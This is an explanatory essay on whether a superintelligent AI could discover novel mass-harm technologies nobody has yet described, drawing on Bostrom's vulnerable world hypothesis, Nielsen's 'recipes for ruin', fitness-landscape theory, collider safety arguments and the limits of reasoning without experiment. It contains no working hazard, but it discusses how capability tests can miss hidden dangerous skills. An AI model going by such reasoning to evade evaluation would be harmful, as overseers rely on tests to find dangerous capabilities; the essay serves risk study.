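# What dangers beyond the known ones a highly capable AI could unlock, and how to estimate them

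## The question and the ideas it rests on

Before releasing a new AI system, developers commonly test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. These tests cover known threats, which are ways of causing mass harm that somebody has already described well enough to test for or guard against. They don't cover novel threats, which are ways of causing mass harm that nobody has yet described or that lie outside every defence people have built. This gap may be tolerable while AI systems know roughly what human experts know. It is much less tolerable with a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it would be better than any person at science and might discover destructive technologies that no person has thought of.

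*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more thorough testing will not close this gap. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. A system that passes a test has the capability in question, but one that fails may have it too. In one benchmark GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited only 5 per cent of a common class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Those testers knew what to look for, whereas a model trained on genomes as well as text might notice a biological danger that biologists had missed and so had written no test for. Developers could not train the model to reveal such a skill either, because training needs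 examples and there are none. A test of general research ability might give some warning without naming a particular weapon, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that warning signs will reliably come before the danger. That doubt rests on a claim about how capabilities develop, so it is less secure than their point about threats nobody has listed.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. These dangers don't require an AI that turns against its makers.

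### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of those drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and others are shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because he sees little sign of particular care in technology policy. But an urn with no black balls would have produced the same history, so the record does not establish that luck was the reason.

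The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn does contain one. More exactly, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He gives that condition three features:

1. Preventive policing is weak. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
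2. Global governance is weak. No dependable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

For Bostrom, a disaster counts as devastation if it does no less harm than killing 15 per cent of all people, or than cutting the world's economic output by more than half for over ten years. The hypothesis is conditional, so it could be true without civilization being doomed. The same technology might do little damage in a world that could stop everyone who tried to misuse it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

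His best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Suppose that a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. In a large enough population, almost any act will appeal to somebody, and hundreds of people who wanted to set off a nuclear explosion could ruin hundreds of cities without coordinating. A more destructive technology could endanger civilization even if it were harder to use, for example if a single incident could kill billions.

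Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities other than cheap weapons. A method of tracking missile submarines might make a nuclear first strike safe for the state that launched it. A profitable process might do slight damage with each use but ruinous damage in total. An experiment might carry a risk of catastrophe that careful people had overlooked. A novel threat could take any of these forms, so someone who looked only for new weapons that a lone attacker could use would miss many possible threats.

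Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor has limits. Inventors get clues about whether a technology will be harmful before they invent it, one discovery leads to others, and many people work at the same time. An AI that did science would be like adding a great many fast researchers. Whether it could also make discoveries that humans never would is a separate question, and perhaps the more important one for novel threats.

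### Questions for an oracle

A "recipe for ruin" is roughly the general form of "easy nukes". In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term for a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedure, close to ungovernable, which could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage to the world. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) sets AI aside and imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether such recipes exist. One question is whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could follow an easy recipe to build a device that destroys the world, without alerting the authorities. Another is whether some easily achieved, low-energy arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would do the same. The answers depend on the laws of physics and on what people can already make,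 not on AI.

The natural objection that great destruction needs a great deal of energy does not rule out every recipe for ruin. Nielsen shows this with a fictional example, Ice-9 from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and converts any liquid water it touches into more of itself. One crystal in the sea would freeze the oceans without a large source of energy, because it only rearranges matter into another form of similar energy.

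Nielsen uses the oracle to separate the question of whether a recipe for ruin exists from the question of whether an AI could find it. Much scepticism about superintelligence addresses only the second question. People reasonably object that no machine will have godlike powers, but a recipe could exist even if they are right. The gap between present human knowledge and complete knowledge is probably enormous, and Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence might radically speed up science without being able to find recipes for ruin. Even if it found one, safeguards might keep the recipe from people, or people who had it might be unwilling or unable to use it. Nielsen has strong doubts about all of these barriers, but his doubts are based on intuition rather than calculation. He also thinks that the existing arguments on both sides are not very good.

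More diligence can't remove that weakness, because the most convincing proof that a recipe for ruin exists would be the recipe itself, and publishing it would create the danger. And, as Nielsen points out, any path to catastrophe that a human can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. So nobody can give a worked example of what only a superintelligence could discover. The lack of one is very little evidence either way, and any evidence we do use has to be indirect.

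### Three routes to a technology

How people or nature arrive at new things is one kind of indirect evidence. Undirected search means trying variants without a model of which will work. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until enough molecules happen to form the pattern of an ice crystal, and then the rest freezes onto it. Biological mutation is undirected in the same sense.

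Trial and error means making small changes, testing each one, and keeping those that help. Airliners became safer largely this way. After several De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the pressurized cabin, and the industry has kept learning from its failures. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the last 50 years, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026).

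In theory-led design, designers use a predictive theory to identify a working configuration before anyone builds it. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, is a good example. Nielsen describes it as an entirely new phenomenon hidden in existing ideas about computation and codes, and its discoverers found it mostly by thinking.

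Real inventions mix these routes, but the distinctions matter because a long safe history of undirected search is only limited evidence that a search guided by theory will be safe. For example, a common argument against Ice-9 is that if such a crystal were possible, it would already have formed in the oceans. Nielsen grants that this makes a chance appearance unlikely. It shows much less about whether someone could design the crystal, because the number of possible arrangements of water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and billions of years of random motion have sampled only an infinitesimal fraction of them. Somebody who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising arrangements.

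### Reachable only by reasoning

The claim that a superintelligence might find things "by pure thought" can be meant in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a technology is reachable only by reasoning if people or machines can obtain it from existing knowledge, including the results of all recorded experiments, by thought and computation alone, and in no other practical way. Public-key cryptography nearly fits this sense. In the weak sense, a technology is reachable only by reasoning if no series of small, tested improvements leads to it, so developers need theory to guide them, though they may still need experiments to finish the job. The atomic bomb fits the weak sense, since physicists had the idea of a chain reaction long before anyone had the material for one.

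To discover a technology of the strong kind, an AI needs only computers, and from the outside its work may look like any other computation. For the weak kind it also needs laboratories, materials and time, which other people can see, count, license or withhold. Nielsen observes that the bottleneck for nuclear weapons, for example, is fissile material, over which a small group of states keeps fairly good control, and not knowledge of designs. If most novel threats are of the weak kind, people can intervene between the idea and the weapon. If some are of the strong kind, they can't count on doing so at the discovery stage, and control has to rest on the AI, on the computers it runs on, or on whatever is needed to put the idea to use. Using a new class of software vulnerability may take very little, since an attacker can do it on the same sort of machine that found it.

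### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

By the end of 2023 Nielsen had come to think that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on accidents of history and existing defences, as well as on physical law and the technology of the day. He had first considered only the latter two. He now thought it too simple to say that the world either contains such a recipe or does not, as the oracle questions suggest. Whether a given molecule sets off a pandemic, for example, depends a great deal on the immune systems it encounters. Fire is a terrible hazard to a town with no defences, but a manageable one where there are fire-resistant buildings, fire brigades and fire codes. This protection is expensive. Nielsen cites a figure of more than $300 billion a year for US spending on fire safety in 2014.

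In his 2026 talk he went further and asked how vulnerable the world is, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. On his account, the great powers could cause enormous mayhem in 1900 but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. The dates and judgements are his own, and he calls his picture of rising dangers heuristic.

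Bostrom had already made part of this correction. He describes vulnerabilities that open when somebody discovers a destructive technology and close when a protective one becomes affordable. The order of invention therefore matters, even if every possible technology is eventually invented. A defence may prevent the damage altogether if it comes before the weapon, but if it comes ten years later, people are exposed for those ten years. Some weapons may have no defence. The oracle's answer therefore needs a date, because a "no" may later become a "yes" even though the laws of physics haven't changed.

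### Additional danger

The danger that AI adds is the risk with AI minus the risk there would have been without it over the same period. We can only observe the world with AI, so we have to estimate the risk without it, which is the baseline. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) quotes a passage in which Nielsen suggests that superintelligence might rapidly uncover recipes for ruin that humans would otherwise have found centuries later or never. "Centuries later" and "never" are different baselines, and they can give very different estimates of the added danger.

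As an invented example, suppose that people without AI would take 300 years on average to discover a particular recipe, that AI cuts the average to 30, and that in each case the chance of discovery stays the same from year to year. The probability of discovery within T years is then 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the average wait. Over 30 years, that is about 9.5 per cent without AI and 63 per cent with it, so AI adds roughly 54 percentage points. Over a thousand years, the figures are about 96 per cent and nearly 100, so AI adds less than 4 points. But if people would never have made the discovery without AI, AI accounts for practically the whole risk over the same thousand years. Nielsen thinks that almost all possible technologies will go uninvented however long people explore, so an estimate should seriously consider the case where people would never make the discovery without AI.

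The long period can also mislead in the other direction, because a discovery next year and one in the year 2900 count as the same event, although the later one might meet defences that do not exist today. The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of period. A developer that compares its new model with a world that already has its rivals' models may find that it adds almost nothing. Every rival could truthfully report the same, even though the models together add a great deal. Trials of AI assistance have a small version of this problem. They measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have AI help, and the result depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

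AI may also speed up defences, and some threats could be less dangerous in a world with AI than in one without it. Nielsen is not hopeful that defences will keep pace by themselves, because new threats often require a response from a whole society, and institutions limit how quickly that can happen. An estimate of the dangers in the world with AI has to account for both the defences that AI helps to invent and the years people will need to put them in place.

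## Theory: why some things cannot be found by gradual search

A design space is the set of all possible versions of something, such as a molecule, machine or plan. Two versions are neighbours if a single small change turns one into the other. For a travelling salesman who must visit every city on a list, each order of visiting is a point in the space, and swapping two cities gives a neighbouring point. This example comes from *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987), a search for general rules about improvement by small changes. If every point has a score for how well it works, the space becomes a landscape, with good designs as peaks and poor ones as valleys. Biologists call it a fitness landscape, because in evolution the score is success at reproducing.

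Trial and error is then a walk uphill that stops at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves, although much better designs may exist elsewhere. A searcher who starts among designs that all score zero can't begin, because no direction leads up. Gradual search needs each small step to bring some reward, so it fails when designs that do nothing surround the one that works. Such a technology is, in the weak sense, reachable only by reasoning.

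### Protein space

Biologists first worked this out for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that mutation had almost no chance of producing a useful protein, because the possible sequences far outnumber the proteins that can ever have existed on Earth.

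Maynard Smith answered him with a word game in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970). The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word on the way must mean something. WORD becomes GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. Protein evolution is limited in the same way. If a useful protein differs from an existing one by two changes, and either change alone ruins the protein, selection will usually remove the ruined version before the second change can occur. Evolution can therefore reach a useful protein without sampling the whole space, but only by a path on which every protein works.

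Maynard Smith gave a condition for such paths to exist. Let N be the number of proteins that one mutation can make from a given protein, and f the fraction of those that work at least as well as the original in some environment. If fN is greater than 1, each working protein leads on average to more than one other, so the paths keep branching and form a large network. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, but the genetic code allows only about 1,000 of them in one mutation, so f must exceed about 1 in 1,000. Useful proteins can be far rarer than that among all possible proteins, provided they cluster together.

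Even then the network need not include everything. In the word game, ALSO and ALTO connect to each other but to no other words, and most eight-letter words are also on small islands like this. Maynard Smith had suggested in an earlier essay, *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), that evolution probably cannot produce some useful proteins for the same reason. An editor's note to the essay gives the inaccessible proportion, p, as the solution below 1 of p = e^((p−1)fN). The formula puts 82 per cent of viable proteins out of reach when fN is 1.1, 20 per cent when it is 2, and 6 per cent when it is 3. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that working neighbours are scattered at random.

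The essay compared the unreachable proteins to the wheel and the magnet, which Maynard Smith thought evolution had never built. He imagined that people might one day write the missing DNA so that farm animals could digest nylon and polythene. These examples look weaker now, because biologists have since found bacteria that swim with a rotary motor, others that grow magnetic crystals, and others that digest by-products of nylon manufacture. The argument about islands is still sound, but anyone who says that gradual search cannot reach a particular thing may just not know the path.

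### The NK model

The NK model gives a way to vary how hard a landscape is to climb. In *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989), N is the number of parts in a design, and K is the number of other parts that affect what each part contributes. (This N is different from Maynard Smith's.) In the simplest version each part has two possible states, 0 and 1. The contribution of part i, written w_i, depends on its own state and on the states of its K partners, so it can take 2^(K+1) values. The model assigns each of these a random number between 0 and 1. The score of the whole design is the average contribution:

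W = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N) / N

Kauffman and Weinberger work through a case with three parts, each of which affects the other two, so N is 3 and K is 2. The design 011 scores 0.53. Only one of the three possible one-part changes improves it, giving 111, which scores 0.70. Every one-part change to 111 lowers the score, so the search ends there. The best design, 100, scores 0.83, but reaching it from 111 means changing two parts, and both halfway designs score less than 111.

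At K = 0 the parts don't affect one another. The searcher can improve each separately, and every uphill walk leads to the same peak, after N/2 steps on average from a random start. At the other extreme, K = N − 1, changing any part alters every contribution at random, so a design's score carries no information about its neighbours' scores. Such a landscape has on average 2^N/(N+1) local optima, which is about 27 billion for 40 parts. The proportion of neighbours that are better halves with each step, so the searcher soon gets stuck.

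The problem is worst for large designs. In simulations with 96 parts, walks ended at an average score of 0.71 when K was 2, but only 0.58 when every part affected every other. A design picked at random would average 0.5. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a complexity catastrophe. They found no such decline when K stayed small as N grew, which suggests that people can keep improving very complicated things by trial and error if the parts don't interact too much.

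Real landscapes probably lie between the extremes. The immune system improves its antibodies through successive mutations, typically in six to eight steps, and Kauffman and Weinberger's model reproduced that number when they set K to about 40. The match is limited evidence because they chose K to produce it, but with K set this way, the model also agreed broadly with several other facts about antibodies. They also said that nobody knew the true shape of the landscape.

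Every design in the NK model works to some extent, so a searcher always has something to compare and gets stuck only because there are too many minor peaks. The model leaves out the hardest case, Maynard Smith's islands of working designs, where a searcher gets stuck because the designs around each island don't work at all.

### Forty choices

Suppose that a device works only if its designer makes 40 yes-or-no choices correctly, and that it does nothing if even one is wrong. There are 2^40 possible designs, or about 1.1 trillion. A designer who guesses blindly and keeps no record of past guesses needs that many attempts on average. If a theory lets the designer test each choice separately, about 40 tests are enough.

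Now suppose the designer can test only the complete device, but has a theory that gives the right answer to each choice with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt then succeeds with probability p^40, so the designer needs 1/p^40 attempts on average.

| Chance of getting each choice right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (blind guessing) | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.6 | 750 million |
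| 0.7 | 1.6 million |
| 0.8 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 |

An accurate theory saves the most trials where partial success gives no signal. Even a perfect theory saves only 39 tests if the designer can test the choices one by one, but a good theory saves more than a trillion attempts if the designer can test only the whole device. The table also suggests that the task can become feasible abruptly as the theory improves. A theory with an accuracy of 0.6 removes more than 99.9 per cent of the work but leaves 750 million attempts, far too many for anything that takes a day to build. Raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the number of attempts from thousands to a few dozen, which a well-funded group could manage.

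The figure of 68 depends on the designer making independent mistakes at each attempt, but theories are often wrong in the same way every time. At an accuracy of 0.9, the designer makes four mistakes on average. A designer who doesn't know which choices are wrong might have to try reversing every possible set of up to four, which takes as many as 102,000 attempts. Blind search would still take about ten million times as many, but the designer now needs a cheap way to run the tests.

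Most real inventions give some partial signals, so finding one takes somewhere between 40 tests and a trillion. Economists have looked in patent records for signs that science helps inventors in this way.

### "Nature would already have done it"

Billions of years of chance events have explored almost none of what is possible, so islands can still matter. This is the reply, as with the fictional Ice-9, to the common objection to worries about undiscovered dangers, which is that nature would already have done something so destructive if it were possible.

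A rough calculation illustrates how few of the possible molecular arrangements the oceans may have tried. They contain about 5 × 10^46 water molecules. If each had moved to a new position every trillionth of a second for 4.5 billion years, there would have been nearly 10^76 moves. If a seed of Ice-9 needed 100 molecules, each in the right one of ten positions, only one of 10^100 possible arrangements would work. The oceans would have tried about one in 10^24 of those arrangements.

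But the same calculation would seem to prove that lakes can't freeze. They do freeze, because in cold enough water a small cluster can grow, and a molecule that joins it in the right place tends to stay. So the number of arrangements shows that chance would have missed Ice-9 only if partly formed seeds also fall apart instead of growing. Nielsen doesn't claim that such a crystal is likely.

Nielsen describes an imaginary planet whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and would be badly misled if they concluded that one was impossible. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would have little reason to suspect the danger. But someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain, with the heat releasing more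 oxygen from the air. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example illustrates the logic but is not evidence that anything similar is possible on Earth.

### Particle colliders

The argument from nature is much stronger for particle colliders. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suggest that the alarm may have started when a magazine published the physicist Frank Wilczek's comparison of strangelets to Ice-9.

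Physicists usually reply that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared the numbers for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Each of its two major detectors would record about 10^17 proton collisions over the life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth, equal to about a hundred thousand complete LHC experimental programmes.

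That number alone provides limited reassurance. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred thousand trials therefore cannot rule out a risk of 3 in 100,000 per programme, which would be intolerable when the possible outcome is the loss of the planet. Including the stars gives far more trials. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programmes in the visible universe, with no sign of any large-scale consequence.

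The natural collisions also have to resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, and Dar and colleagues identified a way they might not. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, any strangelet it creates moves at close to the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision. A collider's beams meet head-on, so they might create a strangelet slow enough to survive. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at the rare cases where two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have collected in the gas that forms stars, and would have destroyed the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for that to happen often. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions at each step, Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

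Ellis and colleagues had to account for the same difference in speed when they considered microscopic black holes. Electrically charged ones from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, but neutral ones might have passed through. The safety argument for neutral ones therefore relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them and still exist.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence about how often planets are destroyed, because observers exist only on planets that survived. Even if a typical region of space were sterilized every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would still look back on an unbroken history. They therefore looked for evidence without this bias. The other planets and many old stars are still intact, and in most scenarios people could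 have survived to see one of them destroyed.

This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, so that anyone who could see it would already be dead. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that catastrophes of this kind happen to a given planet less than about once per billion years. They then took natural collisions to be at least a thousand times as frequent as artificial ones, which gave an upper limit of 10^−12 a year for the risk from accelerators.

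In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the shorter version of this argument in *Nature*. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so for most kinds of catastrophe we can't infer the rate from the age of the Earth. The extended version acknowledges Kent and uses the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. Kent also pointed out that the factor of a thousand depends on assumptions about the physics, and that more cautious assumptions reduce it to ten. He argued that a risk of one in a trillion per year is not obviously small enough, because the loss would include all future generations.

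None of these disputes has turned up a real danger from colliders, but they show how much work a sound argument from nature takes, even in an unusually favourable case. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired the gap in its safety report.

The argument holds when the same process has already happened naturally a great many times, under conditions with no important differences, and when any disaster would have left traces that survivors could see. Colliders come close to meeting these requirements because they repeat natural events. A designed molecule or organism may be the first of its kind anywhere, in which case there have been no natural trials and the past sets no limit on the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not in general cover disasters that become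 possible only with new technology, such as engineered microorganisms.

### When undirected search did find something ruinous

The history of oxygen is evidence against another assumption in the argument from nature, that a destructive discovery would have left nobody to discuss it. The Earth's early air contained almost no oxygen. Then cyanobacteria, a group of microbes, evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. Geologists date the first lasting rise of oxygen in the atmosphere to roughly 2.4 billion years ago. The gas is poisonous to many organisms that evolved without it, and much of the life of that time probably had little protection. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave a poor fossil record.

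Cyanobacteria evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis gradually, without any theory to guide them. Each step presumably helped the cells that took it, and the harm to other organisms didn't stop them. Gradual search can therefore find ruinous things when each step towards them brings an advantage. Some microbes that oxygen poisoned survived in mud and other airless places. Others evolved defences, and some of their descendants came to depend on oxygen for energy. They had a very long time to adapt, but a designed hazard could spread long before living things evolved any defence.

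Organisms have had billions of years to adapt to whatever evolution keeps producing, so the biological dangers they are least prepared for, if any exist, are probably ones that evolution cannot reach through gradual change. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

### Islands and dangers

None of this shows that any dangerous design lies on an island. Maynard Smith ended his 1970 paper by asking what fraction of potentially useful proteins evolution cannot reach, without answering it. The same question is harder to pose for weapons because there is no agreed design space for them.

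It is also hard to be sure that a design is an island, because that depends on how the searcher moves. Kauffman and Levin point out that changing the kind of mutation changes every design's neighbours. Evolution mostly alters what is already there, while an engineer can take a finished part from one machine and put it in another, which may cross a gap that small changes could not. The scores can also change. A half-built device that is useless for its final purpose may be worth selling for another, which creates a path where there seemed to be none. If human tinkering would have reached a dangerous design anyway, an AI that gets there first adds less danger.

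Even a true island may be harmless. In protein space and in the NK model, the score measures how well a design performs its function, and neither theory covers the design's effect on the rest of the world. Public-key cryptography was hard to approach by small improvements, and people mainly use it for protection. Harmful designs might be more common on islands than elsewhere, less common, or absent. Nobody can measure the proportion by sampling, because we only know about the islands that somebody has already reached.

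## Theory: where reasoning runs out and experiment is needed

A designer who can't reach a working design by small steps has to work it out by reasoning instead. Nielsen describes three barriers that could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. The intellectual barrier is that the right idea may be very hard to find, even if it is quick to check once found, as with many mathematical proofs and engineering designs. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. Finding the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s, required an enormous accelerator, although clever detectors probably made the search cheaper. The experimental barrier is that some facts can't be worked out by reasoning and have to be learned by observation or experiment.

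A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at overcoming the intellectual barrier. How quickly it could find new dangers depends heavily on how often it meets the experimental barrier, because laboratories can't run as fast as computers.

### Facts that theory cannot supply

To explain where experiment is unavoidable, Nielsen imagines trying to practise medicine with only a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. Someone might deduce that DNA and the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, are possible. But the theory would presumably allow many other kinds of living thing, and would not show which kind humans are. That depends on how life began and what happened to evolve, and the details of a particular patient also depend on their parents and surroundings. Somebody has to observe these contingent facts, because theory alone does not determine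 them. Such facts matter in the same way in climate science, psychology and astrophysics.

Reasoning alone can achieve much more when an accurate theory already includes the relevant facts. The inventors of public-key cryptography, for example, needed no new measurements.

An AI would not have to observe everything itself, because it could read what people have already recorded. The sequence of the human genome is a contingent fact, but anyone can download it. The experimental barrier therefore consists of the unrecorded facts that a design depends on. Nielsen's criterion does not give the number of these facts for a given technology, and we can't count them for a technology that nobody has thought of.

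The imaginary device from the previous section works only if its designer makes all 40 yes-or-no choices correctly. Suppose theory settles 30 of the choices, and the other ten depend on unrecorded facts. Reasoning alone can then narrow a trillion possible designs to 1,024 but no further, however intelligent the designer is. Finding the right one takes about 500 tests on average if the designer can test only complete devices, but only ten measurements if the designer can measure each missing fact separately. Intelligence still helps at this stage, because the designer has to work out which ten measurements to make.

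A little evidence can also reveal a surprising amount. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have reasoned its way to nuclear weapons, because it would have needed many experiments before they even seemed plausible. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was reason enough to suspect that very large explosions were possible. Its source of power was so puzzling that Newton, a century earlier, had resorted to angels pushing comets into it. Branwen's point is a good one, but designing a weapon also requires knowing which materials on Earth could release energy on that scale, and how, and the Sun gives no hint of either.

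### Predicting water

Even when a theory includes all the relevant facts, its consequences may be hard to see. An emergent phenomenon is behavior of a large collection of parts that is not obvious from the laws governing each part. Nielsen's example is water. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, governs the electrons and nuclei in a water molecule, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids flow. Could someone who knew only the Schrödinger equation have predicted that water would be a liquid, obey the Navier–Stokes equations, and become turbulent?

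Physicists have studied water from first principles for decades, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, they had still not derived the Navier–Stokes equations this way. Scientists found those equations in the nineteenth century, long before quantum mechanics, by treating a fluid as a continuous substance and checking the results against real flows.

A dangerous emergent phenomenon might already follow from textbook theories and recorded facts without anyone having noticed. Nielsen expects that existing theories contain a great many undiscovered phenomena and that a superintelligence would find many of them. He suspects that AI systems for designing proteins may already be using principles that their makers don't know about.

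He expects this but says he does not know the answer. The example of water suggests some caution, since physicists knew exactly what they were trying to derive and still found it hard. Someone looking for an unknown phenomenon would not have that advantage. But they might not need to derive a law, because a good enough simulation could show that something happens before anyone understands why. Somebody would still need a reason to simulate the right materials under the right conditions.

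### Three frames of a falling apple

Experiments would be less of a bottleneck if a superintelligence could learn far more from each observation than people do. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a bold version of this claim. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. After seven weeks and about four million bits, people have received what amounts to one picture, and they have ten years to study it before the next arrives. By the third picture, physicists have a good theory of the senders' universe, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

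Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it gives no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But the limit is high, because n bits can in principle single out one theory from 2^n. That means 20,000 bits would be enough to identify any law that fits on a page of text, and an ordinary photograph contains far more than that.

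However, the bits have to be relevant. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that a 400-megapixel photograph reveals almost nothing if the lens cap is on. A video of falling apples is similarly poor evidence about gravity. In Newton's theory the apples attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. Even in a perfect vacuum, each apple would move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

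Many theories also fit the same frames. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. A rule for comparing two theories, A and B, shows why more video would not help:

P(A given the frames) / P(B given the frames) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(frames given A) / P(frames given B)]

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the last term is 1, so the frames don't change the comparison, and neither would a million similar ones. The AI can then choose only by simplicity, which may favour the wrong theory. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, it would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture lay out of sight. It would also be hard to tell from the frames how gravity changes with distance, because its pull increases by only about three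 parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from tiny discrepancies in the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced either theory from these pictures would have been wrong.

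Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. He claims only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, and titotal accepts that an AI might write down the equations while playing with mathematics. Defenders add that general relativity is very compact, with few equally simple rivals. That could explain how it got onto the list, but the frames would still be weak evidence that it was true.

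A real superintelligence would have far more data than a few frames, as titotal acknowledges, and it could look up general relativity. The dispute still matters for facts that nobody has recorded. If an AI can get the right theory onto a short list using very little data, it may need only one well-chosen experiment to identify it, but it would still have to do that experiment.

### When the equation is known but too big to solve

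Chemistry is a good test of how far reasoning can go when the theory is accurate, because physicists have known the governing equation for a century. The obstacle is the size of the calculation. Electrons repel one another, so chemists can't solve the equation for each electron separately. A full description needs a number for every possible combination of electron positions. If we divide space into K points in each of three directions, N electrons have K^(3N) combinations.

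With ten points in each direction, one electron needs 1,000 numbers, and each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, so they need 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

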